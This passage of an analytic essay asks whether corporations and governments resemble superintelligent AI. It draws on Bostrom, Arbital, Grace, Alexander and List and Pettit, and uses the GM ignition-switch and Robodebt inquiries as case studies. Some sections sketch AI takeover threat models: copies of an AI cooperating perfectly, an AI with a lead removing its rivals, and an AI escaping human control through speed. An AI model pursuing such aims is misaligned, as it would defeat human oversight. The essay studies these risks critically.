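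Kolt notes as a counterpoint that law has dealt for centuries with widespread harm from corporations and governments, which also have superhuman capabilities. Courts have had to ask how careful a "reasonable corporation" should be and whether a government can have a guilty mind. Kolt calls the law's record on such questions, "to put it diplomatically, mixed", but does not go through the cases. This assessment is less favourable than the claim that societies have built methods that work. Kolt adds that legal recognition helped to create corporations powerful enough to shape the law to their own, sometimes antisocial, ends.

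A British case illustrates society's mixed record in managing corporations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter prosecution of the operating company collapsed in 1990 because the law required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty, and prosecutors could not provide it. In 2007 Parliament passed a law that allows a jury to convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its activities. The correction took twenty years, a delay that would be harder to accept for an agent whose abilities are growing quickly than for ferry companies.

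## The view that organisations are not superintelligent in the sense that matters

Some writers doubt that organisations are superhuman in the way that people fear AI will be. They accept that Boeing can design an airliner that no engineer could design alone, but point out that it does so by dividing the work into pieces that ordinary people can manage. Hiring more staff lets a company get more thinking done on more subjects, but that thinking is not much faster or deeper than that of its best employees. People worry about superintelligent AI because of the speed and depth of its thinking. If these writers are right, the harm that companies have done and society's success in restraining them reveal little about how such an AI would behave.

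Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A company can appoint a spokeswoman, but she is only one person, and working for the company doesn't make her more intelligent.

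### Bostrom's three forms

By 2014 Bostrom had distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

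Companies lack superhuman speed. AISafety.info points out that no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop owned by the American retail chain Target. An employee can step in as quickly as anyone else would, but the company adds no thinking at that moment. Its managers spent months or years beforehand working out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

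Organisations probably lack superhuman quality of thought too. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect it. Some problems have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately. Physicists can't divide up a theory that nobody has yet imagined the way clerks can divide up a pile of invoices. Bostrom thinks some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs may be like this.

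Companies come closest to collective superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom defines collective superintelligence as far better than whatever already exists, so no existing company can qualify.

An organisation could make serious mistakes and still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. He imagines one with efficient, well-coordinated workers that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but that neglects a catastrophic risk and collapses. He would still call it a collective superintelligence if its abilities were great enough, because he separates intelligence from wisdom, the ability to get the important things roughly right.

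### The Arbital checklist

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has a standard list of the properties that would make an AI advanced enough for its goals to become a safety problem. Its article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* applies a more detailed test by examining which of these properties companies have in full. The aim is to avoid sliding from "better than a person at some things" to "superintelligent", which is easy to do because intelligence comes in degrees.

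Companies have some of these capabilities simply because their employees do. One is general intelligence, the ability to solve problems in many unrelated fields. A tyre maker, for example, can also fight a lawsuit and lobby a minister. Another is strategic awareness, an understanding of the wider world and the company's position in it. A third is the ability to model human psychology well enough to deceive people.

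One difference between organisations and a superintelligence is how predictable they are. Arbital uses the term "Vingean unpredictability", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for the difficulty of working out exactly what a much cleverer agent will do. It calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot anticipate all its possible strategies. In the strong version, people would not see why a strategy works even if someone described it to them beforehand. Companies are not generally like this, because people of similar intelligence can usually follow their plans. Arbital makes an exception for companies whose researchers know something about a field that outsiders don't, such as a chip maker with an unpublished manufacturing process.

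Arbital also considers two kinds of efficiency. An agent's beliefs are efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer cannot find predictable mistakes in them. A large company's share price may meet this standard even though the company's own beliefs do not, and Arbital notes that the price often falls sharply after the company does something stupid. A few companies may come close to efficient beliefs on some questions by running internal prediction markets, where staff bet on things like whether a product will ship on time.

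An agent's plans are efficient if the observer cannot think of a better way to achieve the agent's goals. According to Arbital, companies also fail this test, because people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and there is no known method for combining many people's strategic judgement as prediction markets combine their forecasts. The fact that people can see better strategies is weaker evidence than it looks, since critics are good at spotting them once the old strategy has failed. A fairer test would require critics to write down their alternative before the outcome is known.

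Companies also do little to improve their own basic thinking, most of which happens in brains they cannot redesign, and Arbital says that attempts at improvement often produce bureaucracy instead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that all efforts to make organisations and networks more efficient raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. At 2% a year, capacity would double in 35 years. Some of the effort only prevents decline, because circumstances change and organisations soon stop suiting them.

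### Goals and the people who pursue them

The last item is coherence of goals. Coherence theorems are mathematical results showing that, under certain conditions, an agent must choose as if it were maximising expected utility or else make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Companies do not meet the conditions and, according to Arbital, neither do the people in them.

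A group can have incoherent preferences even if its members do not. Suppose a board of three directors is choosing a site for a factory. The first ranks the options Leeds, Lyon, Turin, the second ranks them Lyon, Turin, Leeds, and the third ranks them Turin, Leeds, Lyon. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to Lyon, Lyon to Turin, and Turin to Leeds. It could keep paying to switch to a site it prefers and end up back at the one it started with.

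Employees and directors also have interests of their own. An executive may turn down a profitable scheme because she could be prosecuted for it. In Arbital's extreme example, a company might gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but much of the benefit would go to people other than those who risked prison. This limits Stross's comparison of companies' need for money with mammals' need to breathe. Arbital notes that companies sometimes act as if they want to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy in the face of competition.

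But a company can do great harm without pursuing one goal consistently. Arbital accepts that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards outsiders, but argues that even their staff would refuse to be turned into paperclips. This gives some reassurance that companies won't cause human extinction, though very little that they won't cause lesser harms such as lung cancer.

### Differences from a single-minded AI

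Arbital then compares companies with a paperclip maximiser. Such an AI could copy itself as more computing power became available, and the copies might cooperate perfectly. *Superintelligence* calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and predicts that such a clan would avoid the disagreements that slow human groups. The AI could also grow into one very large mind, instead of many small ones that have to explain things to each other in words.

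An AI could think much faster in series, meaning one step after another, which matters when each step depends on the last. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an AI project that is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the AI could think a thousand times faster than a person, those two months would contain about 167 years of human-speed thought, while a company with the same lead would have only two months' worth.

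Companies also have to deal with other companies, governments, customers and suppliers, all made up of people who think at the same speed. They have a reason to cooperate because they will need one another again. An AI with a large enough lead might remove its rivals instead. The comparison is less reassuring for the most powerful governments, because few outsiders can punish their leaders. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* treats these governments as a fairer test than companies.

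The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, however, and its inventors gave it some of these traits by definition. Copying is routine for software, but perfect cooperation between copies is a guess, and being a computer program does not give an agent the goal of turning people into paperclips. Arbital itself describes these traits as potential differences.

### Companies that also use AI

Many of the contrasts assume that people do all of a company's thinking, an assumption that can quickly become outdated. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. The company could have picked its strongest player, but would probably not have played much above that person's level. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, so a company could now enter a program instead of a person.

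| | Single-minded AI | Company staffed only by people | Company that also uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Runs more copies of itself | Recruits and trains each employee | Copies its software but not its managers |
| Speed | Acts before people can react | Is no faster than its staff | Is fast until a person has to approve something |
| One large mind | Expands a single mind | Relies on people talking to each other | Can consult a large AI model, but managers must judge the advice |
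| Self-improvement | Rewrites its own algorithms | Trains and reorganises staff | Improves its software but not its directors' brains |
| Concern for members | Has no human members to consider | Depends on people who can refuse | Has fewer people in a position to refuse |

Automation makes a company better able to compete with an advanced AI, but also more like one. Grace argues that AI should be judged against people equipped with the best available tools. An AI agent that made art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, she writes, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use AI art programs. Her argument depends on people being able to use the tools well enough to keep up. If managers approve advice they can't assess, the company acts at the AI's speed but with little human control.

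Some restraints on organisations do not depend on whether humans do the work. A highly automated company still has rivals and needs customers, and courts can punish its directors as long as the law requires them to be human.

### Whether individual intellect is what gives power

Grace also challenges the assumption that depth of intellect is what matters. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from a society that coordinates well, and a genius in that society lives much like anyone else.

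Grace applies the same reasoning to invention. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann therefore could not match the whole project by itself. If power comes mostly from numbers of people, shared knowledge and coordination, then organisations have the kind of superiority that has mattered most so far.

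This is a good objection to the claim that a single AI slightly cleverer than a person is more dangerous than a government. It is weaker when applied to large numbers of AI systems. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, although people might deny them the legal rights and positions they would need to use those advantages.

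### What a resemblance can prove

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, agreed with Chiang that companies resemble the AI people fear, but not that this makes the fear misplaced. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects future AI systems to have similar knowledge of what people value and a similar lack of incentive to act on it. He argues that the resemblance is no more evidence about whether the fear is justified than calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole is evidence about whether black holes exist.

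Alexander also objects to Chiang's claim that technology executives are projecting their own faults onto machines. As a psychiatrist, he has seen amateur therapists decide that a woman who fears her husband hates their children must secretly hate them herself. The therapists then learn that the husband was abusing the children. Alexander adds that the worry about AI began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago.

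Several commenters replied that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous, not that AI is safe. That is a fair defence of part of his essay, and Alexander's post offers little direct evidence that AI is dangerous. Alexander's point about inference also applies to his own side, because if AI's resemblance to companies cannot show that it is safe, the harm that companies do cannot by itself show that AI will be dangerous.

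Arbital describes several versions of the mistake. The noncentral fallacy is treating an unusual member of a category as if it were typical. Calling companies superintelligences invites this because the word can suggest either a machine that could kill everyone or a firm that sells shoes. "Reference class tennis" is a dispute in which each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits its forecast. "Precedented therefore harmless" is the argument that people have survived something similar and so have nothing to fear. By that reasoning, a supernova would be manageable because governments have so far managed hydrogen bombs, which also work by fusion. The last version is derailing, which means insisting that companies are "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

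Grace's argument about corporations does not quite fit any of these descriptions, because she uses it to identify a gap in the case for catastrophe, not to show that AI is safe. The differences Arbital lists might fill that gap, if real AI systems turn out to have those traits.

### Managing an agent without matching its intellect

People who want to learn from the management of organisations can accept most of this view. A tax inspector may know far less about a multinational's finances than its accountants do, but she can demand records, compare them with the bank's and impose a penalty if they don't match. The features of the company that matter to her are its greater knowledge and its preference for paying less tax, and neither requires superintelligence.

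Organisations are also easier to restrain, because they are slow, they leave records, and people can usually understand their plans. If a method fails to restrain them, it will probably also fail on a faster and less intelligible agent with similar incentives, unless the failure had a specifically human cause, such as an inspector's friendship with the manager she was inspecting. Successes are less likely to carry over. If an inspector caught a company because a bookkeeper sent her the real accounts, that is weak evidence that inspection would work on an agent that employs no bookkeepers.

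## Whether an organisation's decisions are its own and whether anyone understands them

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that a company's board can't always follow the majority of its directors if it also wants its views to be consistent. Their theory of group agency is probably the best-known argument that some organisations have beliefs and aims of their own. Kuipers needed something like it to show that Apple was more than the managers who outvoted Steve Jobs.

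### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors agree to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious and the device works. They then answer both questions.

| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director follows the rule correctly. A and B believe the danger is serious, A and C believe the device works, and only A believes both, so B and C refuse to buy it. Taken together, these three majority views break the rule that all the directors accepted.

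List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, conclude that a group can end up with irrational views even when each member is perfectly rational. They call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a narrower version of it in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and would hold the defendant liable. The scholars asked whether the court should count the judges' votes on each issue or their votes on liability.

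If the board votes separately on the danger and the device and lets those votes settle the purchase, it buys a device that two of its three directors oppose buying. If it votes only on the purchase, it turns the device down, even though its majority views on the danger and the device support buying it.

List and Pettit also describe a more extreme case, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions, it approves the sacrifice that every member opposes.

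Most groups have to act on their views or explain them, so they cannot ignore such contradictions. Their past decisions limit what they can consistently decide next. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When its members vote in September on whether to cut other spending, they can no longer treat it as a new question.

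### The impossibility theorem

Other methods besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit looked for a method of combining members' views that would always give the group a complete, consistent and logically closed set of views. A complete set includes a position on every question, a consistent set never contains both a claim and its denial, and a closed set contains everything that follows from its claims.

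They also wanted the method to meet three conditions. It should work whatever the members think, provided each member's views are rational in the same sense. It should treat members equally, so that only the number who support a claim matters, not who they are. And it should treat claims equally, so that the group's view of each claim depends only on members' views of that claim, and in the same way for every claim. The theorem is that no method can do all this when a group of two or more members must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

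The example of the three directors shows why. "The danger is serious", "the device works" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so a method that treats members and claims equally must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting the third claim commits the board to accepting the first two. List and Pettit's proof extends this to groups of other sizes.

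The result resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of options, and *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two. The board that preferred Leeds to Lyon, Lyon to Turin and Turin to Leeds had the kind of problem Arrow studied, while the safety board's problem concerns what is true rather than what anyone prefers.

Real groups cope by relaxing one of the requirements. Discussion sometimes brings members' views closer together. If members can be placed in a single order so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, majority voting gives an odd-numbered group the views of its middle member. A group can also vote on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows, although people often disagree about which claims are the reasons.

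Another option is to require more than a simple majority. With three claims, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. On a board of three that means unanimity, so the directors in the example would have no collective view about the danger, the device or the purchase. Or the group can give one person the final say. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly give their directors this kind of authority, subject to a possible shareholder revolt.

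### Whether the group is an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has aims and a picture of how things are, and acts on that picture to achieve those aims. A group can do this only if its views are consistent enough to act on. The dilemma shows that staying consistent may require the group to hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit argue that the group's views depend on its members' views as a whole, not on a separate mind, and that nobody can work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that question alone.

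An individualist would reply that the directors adopted the rule, cast the votes and will sign the cheque, so "the company decided" is shorthand for a longer account of what A, B and C did. List and Pettit can answer that the longer account is often less useful. A salesman who knew only that two of the three directors opposed the purchase would wrongly expect to lose the sale. If he knew instead that the company votes on reasons and had already accepted both, he would correctly expect to make the sale, even without knowing who the directors were.

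This refutes the simple view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. An individualist can still count the voting rule among the facts about individuals, since people made the rule and keep following it. Sometimes members' private motives explain the result better, as they would if B blocked the purchase by pretending to think the danger was minor. Where one person has the final say, the group's decision is that person's decision. So whether a decision is the organisation's own can vary between organisations, and between decisions in the same one.

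The theory helps people decide what to change after a bad decision. Replacing a director may help if the decision came from that person's judgement, but if it came from the procedure, new directors who follow the same procedure may well repeat it. A board does not become superhuman, or even cleverer than its members, by following its own rule consistently.

### Two failures, and who knew about them

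When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. An organisation may also do something that nobody in it understands as a whole, because different people know different parts, routines produce results that nobody chose, warnings don't reach the top, or there is too much for anyone to read. Official inquiries into two disasters, one at a car maker and one in a government, show how each of these happens.

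General Motors (GM) sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine, which also cut the power assistance for steering and brakes and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014. It has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from opening, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124.

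The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the delay for GM's board in 2014. In 2015 GM paid $900 million under a deal with prosecutors and accepted the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The two investigations found roughly this sequence of events.

| When | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Some GM employees | Airbags don't work with the ignition off | Nothing yet, as the switch was not on sale |
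| 2002 | The engineer in charge of the switch | It turned more easily than GM's specification allowed | Approved it |
| 2004–05 | Engineers and two safety executives | Drivers could turn off the engine by accident | Classed this as a nuisance and sent advice to dealers |
| 2006 | The same engineer and some colleagues | New cars would have a stiffer switch | Kept the old part number |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin police officer and Indiana University | The switch position had probably disabled the airbags in a fatal crash | Wrote reports |
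| 2011 | GM lawyers and an airbag engineer | Airbags were failing in cars with the ignition off | Called a meeting with GM's safety investigators |
| 2012 | Some GM safety staff | The switch was a deadly defect | Delayed the recall while they prepared answers |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's lawyer | GM had changed the switch | Showed it by taking switches apart |

The Australian case is Robodebt, a government scheme that demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and honestly reports no income while claiming benefits. The calculation treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and produces a debt she doesn't owe.

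Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, told the Department of Social Services about it in October 2014. The next month Social Services received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission that later investigated found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Human Services officials told their minister in a brief that the law might have to change, and Social Services raised the point with them repeatedly that month and the next.

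The Australian government adopted the Robodebt scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years (barnoldlaw, 2023). The Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued by a government of the opposing party, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It accuses the ministers responsible of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years.

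### Divided knowledge

GM's engineers needed to combine two facts, each known to some GM employees: the switch could slip out of position on the road, and the airbags depended on its position. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt, one of the affected models, in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail. So they asked whether a repair was worth the cost. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs.

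GM had tried to guard against this kind of ignorance. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a review committee that included engineers who worked on many parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would notice if a fault in one system affected another. In March 2005 the committee received two "best solutions" to the stalling problem, neither of which improved the switch. Having the right specialists on the committee was evidently not enough when they thought stalling was only an inconvenience.

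Some courts add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. That may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't mean that any person or committee ever combined those facts and drew the conclusion.

GM also failed the test of consistency that List and Pettit set for a group agent. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. Many employees had known since 2004 that the switch could cut a car's electrical systems, and the Cobalt's performance manager had argued at the time that losing power steering and brakes made it a safety problem. By GM's own standard, the switch also called for a recall, but GM took almost four more years to issue one. On this question GM looks more like a group failing to act as one agent than like a superhuman agent.

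### Routines nobody chose

The engineers' mistake had such large effects because of how GM classified faults. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that staff called the switch a "customer satisfaction" problem, and so they judged repairs by their cost. They closed the first engineering inquiry in 2005 because no solution offered "an acceptable business case". A dangerous car could stay on the road without anyone deciding that it should, because staff had put the fault in the wrong category and then followed the usual procedure.

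GM normally gave a redesigned part a new number, but the engineer who improved the switch in 2006 did not. Because the switch appeared unchanged, investigators later could not understand why newer cars had such different accident records. GM also had habits that no manager would have made official policy. GM Authority (2014) describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen and then did nothing.

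In Robodebt, officials adopted assumptions they had not examined. In extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, the Commissioner criticises internal legal advice for apparently assuming that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. This assumption allowed the department to add a penalty to a debt that might not exist. Software can also apply a routine without anyone considering the person affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended removing any feature that let the warning on a vulnerable person's file expire automatically.

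But officials proposed averaging, and ministers approved it. Routines that nobody chose explain some of the harm that the scheme did to particular people, but not why the scheme existed.

### Filtering on the way up

At GM, a suspected defect had to get past a group of investigators, a weekly review meeting and a committee before three vice-presidents voted on a recall. If each stage forwarded seven out of ten serious warnings, only about a third would reach the vice-presidents. The ignition switch problem reached the weekly meeting in 2005, but those present decided that it was not a safety problem. In 2007 the investigators brought the Cobalt's airbag failures to the same meeting, but they had not connected the failures with the switch and did not follow them up. *Thirteen deaths one missing path*, an article in the newsletter Inner Frontiers for Outer Impact, quotes Valukas's finding that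 "nobody raised the problem to the highest levels of the company".

The language GM staff used weakened their warnings. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation that taught employees to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An executive reading a report written this way would have to guess how worried its author was.

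Some of the filtering was deliberate. According to the facts GM accepted in its deal with the U.S. Department of Justice, in 2005 a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. A dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

In Robodebt, the warning about the law reached a minister's brief but did not stop the proposal. Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme are meant to keep such warnings attached to a decision. One is that a proposal should include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, including when it goes to Cabinet ministers. Another would give departments three months to finish draft legal advice or record why they had not. The Commissioner also wanted managers to respond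 to what front-line staff told them, and senior officials to spend some time doing front-line work.

### Sheer volume

Organisations filter information partly because their leaders can't read all of it. By the end of 2013 GM had sent its regulator 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled models, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. The Center, a campaign group, criticises Valukas for ignoring them. The claims were certainly a warning that GM could have studied, but many probably had nothing to do with the ignition switch. If GM had passed every claim to its chief executive, the chief executive would have struggled to tell which ones mattered.

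Before Robodebt, Australian officials checked about 20,000 mismatches between declared and recorded income each year. The scheme affected far more people, and because no official could have known all their circumstances, individual injustices were hidden. The rule that caused them was still visible, because one formula produced the debts and a single worked example is enough to show what was wrong with it. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social security expert Peter Whiteford says people had long known that recipients' earnings were not stable.

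### What the inquiries could reconstruct

Valukas and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents. One reader spending a minute on each document, for 2,000 working hours a year, would need about 340 years to read them. Valukas reported within three months, because a team can search for what matters and ask witnesses about it. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Robodebt inquiry heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents, which would take one reader about eight years at the same speed. In both cases investigators produced an account that an ordinary reader can follow, although probably nobody understood the whole story while it was happening.

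They had less success establishing who had decided what, and why. Valukas complained that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any actual decision-maker, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), an article by NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. Shared responsibility doesn't explain everything, though, because he also found that a single engineer had approved the substandard switch.

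Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. A year later, GM admitted that some of its staff had delayed the recall and kept the matter outside the normal process, and prosecutors charged the company with a scheme to conceal the defect. The later account is probably more reliable on this point, since Valukas's law firm already worked for GM and he helped represent the company in its deal with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) told him at the time that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges.

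The Royal Commission did not settle individual responsibility for Robodebt either. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reported that a sealed chapter referred people for possible civil and criminal action. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a second long investigation of the same events, which examined whether six people referred to it had behaved corruptly. Documents can show that a warning reached someone, but they are much weaker evidence of whether that person read it and what they thought.

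Both are also cases where the harm became obvious and somebody paid for a large inquiry. Most decisions never get this attention, and some of them might be much harder to explain.

### Not understood, or not understandable

The claim that no one could have understood an organisation's behaviour, even with a reasonable effort, needs much stronger evidence than the claim that no one understood it at the time. Only the first claim would suggest that the behaviour is beyond human understanding.

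For the GM switch, the second claim was false by 2007 at the latest. The Indiana University researchers, studying a single crash, suggested that the key's position had stopped the airbags from opening, and they cited GM's bulletin about the switch. GM had the same bulletin, records of other crashes and the engineers who had designed the car.

In Robodebt, even the first claim is false for the most important fact, which is that averaging conflicted with the law. The people who wrote the November 2014 advice understood this months before the government adopted averaging. Better understanding would not have been enough, because those who understood also needed the power to stop the scheme or to persuade someone who could. The Cobalt's performance manager was in much the same position at GM in 2005.

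Hindsight makes past events look easier to understand than they were. Valukas knew which part had failed when he began his review, whereas GM's staff had to pick it out from many other complaints. A fairer test would give reviewers only the records that existed on a certain date, including complaints about faults that later proved harmless, without telling them which fault mattered. They would have to find the dangerous fault before the organisation had to act, without raising so many false alarms that managers would stop listening. If they succeeded, people at the time could have understood the problem.

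One failure to explain a decision would not prove that no one could have understood it, since the reviewers might have needed more staff or a better way of searching. That claim would become much more credible if several independent teams with full access and good tools kept failing, or gave incompatible explanations of the same decision.

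## Which tasks organisations do better than their best member

One test of whether an organisation is superhuman is whether it does a task better than its best member could alone. This is more direct than asking whether it is hard to understand, which it can be without being especially clever. Robert Miles, whose video summarises the comparison between corporations and misaligned superintelligence, thinks the answer depends on the task. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer, but a calculator also beats everyone at arithmetic, so being the best at one task isn't enough to make something superhuman.

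For simplicity, Miles ignores companies' use of AI and looks at how people combine their thinking. People can divide a task among specialists, choose the best of many ideas, or work on many things at once. Economists and psychologists have also studied what happens when people pool their estimates.

### Dividing the work

In Miles's example, a rocket team has one person who knows about engines and others who know about aerodynamics, structures and electronics. Nobody could match all of them in their own subjects, so the team has a broader range of skills than any human. But the rocket's engine is only as good as the engine designer can make it. If she misses a flaw that only a better engine designer would notice, the aerodynamics expert probably won't find it.

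Division of labour works best when people can work on parts separately and combine them afterwards, as census workers do. On a rocket, by contrast, a heavier engine may need a stronger frame, so the specialists have to keep telling each other about changes. A team of four contains six pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 40 contains 780. Organisations use departments and managers to reduce the number of conversations, but as a result some important ones never happen. For example, GM's engineers assessed the ignition switch without knowing that the airbags depended on it.

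### Choosing the best of many ideas

Strategies and creative ideas are harder to divide up, but a company can ask many people for suggestions and use the best. Miles models the quality of each idea as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If the company collects *n* independent ideas and always picks the best, the expected quality of its choice is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

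| Number of ideas | *m* | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |

Miles's figures in the video are lower and fit a standard deviation of about 10, but they show the same diminishing returns. Going from one person to 100 adds 50 points, and the next 900 people add only 15. He counts the team of 1,000 as clearly superintelligent, since one person would have an idea that good only about once in 1,700 attempts. But the team will never have an idea that no human could think of. He leaves viewers to work out the result for seven billion people, which is about 228 if the bell curve still holds at such extremes.

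As Miles says, even this model overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best falls to 100 + 20*m*√(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best from a thousand people is only 146, lower than from a hundred people with independent ideas.

Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. Suppose the ideas are independent, but the managers' ratings have a correlation of *r* with their true quality. The idea they choose has an expected quality of 100 + 20*mr*. If *r* is 0.5, choosing from a thousand ideas gives about 132, almost the same as perfect judges would get from ten. If the managers can't tell good ideas from bad ones, the expected quality is 100, the same as from asking one person.

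Miles illustrates this with move 37 from one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but in Miles's view it more or less won the game. He argues that a company of human Go players would almost certainly have rejected it even if someone had suggested it. Companies can rely less on judgement when tests are cheap. A retailer can try a hundred versions of a web page and count the sales, but a rocket company can't launch a hundred designs to find out which ones work. It has to judge them from blueprints, which takes much the same skill as designing a rocket.

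Miles's other example is the chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against "the World" in 1999. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet. Four young players recommended moves, and participants argued about them on a public message board and voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Even with plenty of time, a large crowd could lose to one exceptional player, though Kasparov had the advantage of being able to read the crowd's message board. But he wasn't on the World team, so we can't tell from the result whether the crowd played better than its strongest member would have alone.

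### Pooling estimates

A group can pool its estimates without anyone recognising which is best. Suppose a hundred employees forecast next year's sales, each with a typical error of £20 million. If their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of £2 million, because the error is divided by the square root of the number of people. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about £10 million, and asking more people hardly reduces it.

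Voting has a similar weakness. Suppose that nine questions in ten are easy, and each voter has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The tenth is misleading, and each voter has only a 40% chance. One person will be right 85% of the time, a majority of seven people about 93%, and a majority of 101 only about 90%, because the largest group is almost certain to get the easy questions right and the misleading one wrong. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) describes two models in which people rely on several clues, some of which mislead many of them at once. In most of the situations modelled, accuracy peaked at a limited number of people, often a small one.

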